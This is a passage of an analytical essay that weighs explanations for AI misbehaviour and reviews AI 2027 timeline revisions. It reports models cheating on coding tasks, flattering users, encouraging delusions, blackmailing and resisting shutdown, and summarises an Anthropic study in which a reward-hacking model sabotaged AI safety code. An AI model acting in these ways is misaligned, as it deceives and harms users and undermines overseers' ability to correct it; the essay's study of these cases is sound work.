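| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheats on coding tasks | Medium | Medium | High |
| Grok's antisemitism | Low | Medium | High |
| ChatGPT's flattery after an update | Medium | Medium | High |
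| Chatbots encourage delusions | Medium | Low | High |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Medium | Medium | High |
| Bizarre responses to prompts designed to break the rules | High | Low | Medium |
| Polite, useful answers in most conversations | Medium | High | Medium |

Ordinary faults best explain most of the misbehaviour. They are weakest at explaining the blackmail and the refusal to be shut down, because as far as anyone knows nobody had rewarded the models for either. Human-like goals explain those two better, since human writing is full of characters who will do anything to survive. But they don't explain as well why models went along with users' delusions, because most people would stop agreeing with a friend who was losing touch with reality.

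Many of these differences are small. Suppose blackmail has a 50 percent chance of turning up in such tests if the goals are alien and 60 percent if they are human-like, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Six independent observations of that strength would move someone from even odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of human-like goals. But the six items are not independent, since several involve models from the same company, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose them because they looked bad.

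The row on rule-breaking prompts best separates alien from human-like goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's behaviour under exotic inputs is a reasonable guide to what it would do if it became smarter and its circumstances changed. Barnett and colleagues reply that we have no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligence's inputs to trip it up. That is probably true of outsiders, but an AI that pursues a goal hard chooses some of its own inputs. Mink, the chatbot in the book's example, ends up seeking whatever text most strongly sets off its engagement detector, and such a search leads to inputs that no one tested.

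The three explanations can also be true together. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, shows how one can lead to another. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of tests. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

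Yudkowsky could point out that a narrow fault in training produced a broad tendency that nobody wanted. But the remedy suggests that the tendency had a human source. In human writing, people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, and the model seems to have learned to connect the two. Mounk mentions a similar possibility, that AI systems learn how to behave from the science fiction in their training data, including plots about taking over the world. If so, some of the danger comes from imitating people's fears about AI, and developers could reduce it by changing the training data.

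### Dates that move both ways

Yudkowsky gives no date for the catastrophe, so the accusation that believers keep postponing the end applies better to allies who do give dates. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since graded it. In February 2026 the group reported that progress on measurable quantities during 2025 had run at very roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three:

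24 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 by the time it published. In November 2025 he said it was around 2030, which some critics treated as a prophet's retreat. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, then moved the group's dates more than a year earlier, partly because the length of the tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every four months.

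A predicted date can keep receding without the forecaster deceiving themselves. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the median date would always be between six and seven years away, however long people had already waited. But the chance of 30 years passing without AGI would be only about 4 percent, so a forecaster who had given the same answer for all that time should have begun to doubt the 10 percent.

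We should expect someone who follows the evidence to revise forecasts in both directions. If a forecaster already knows that next year she will choose a later date, she should choose it now, so she should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. By contrast, when Christ did not return in 1843, William Miller's followers settled on 22 October 1844, and when that day passed too, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. The AI Futures Project published numbers that outsiders could check, admitted that progress had been slower than in its scenario, and then switched to earlier dates when progress sped up.

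So the charge of endless postponement doesn't fit the group's record so far, though a handful of revisions in two years is little evidence, and the group graded its own forecasts. The grades also cover only how fast AI systems improved. Accurate forecasts of 2025 test scores are hardly any evidence that AI will kill everyone, as it does at the end of the scenario.
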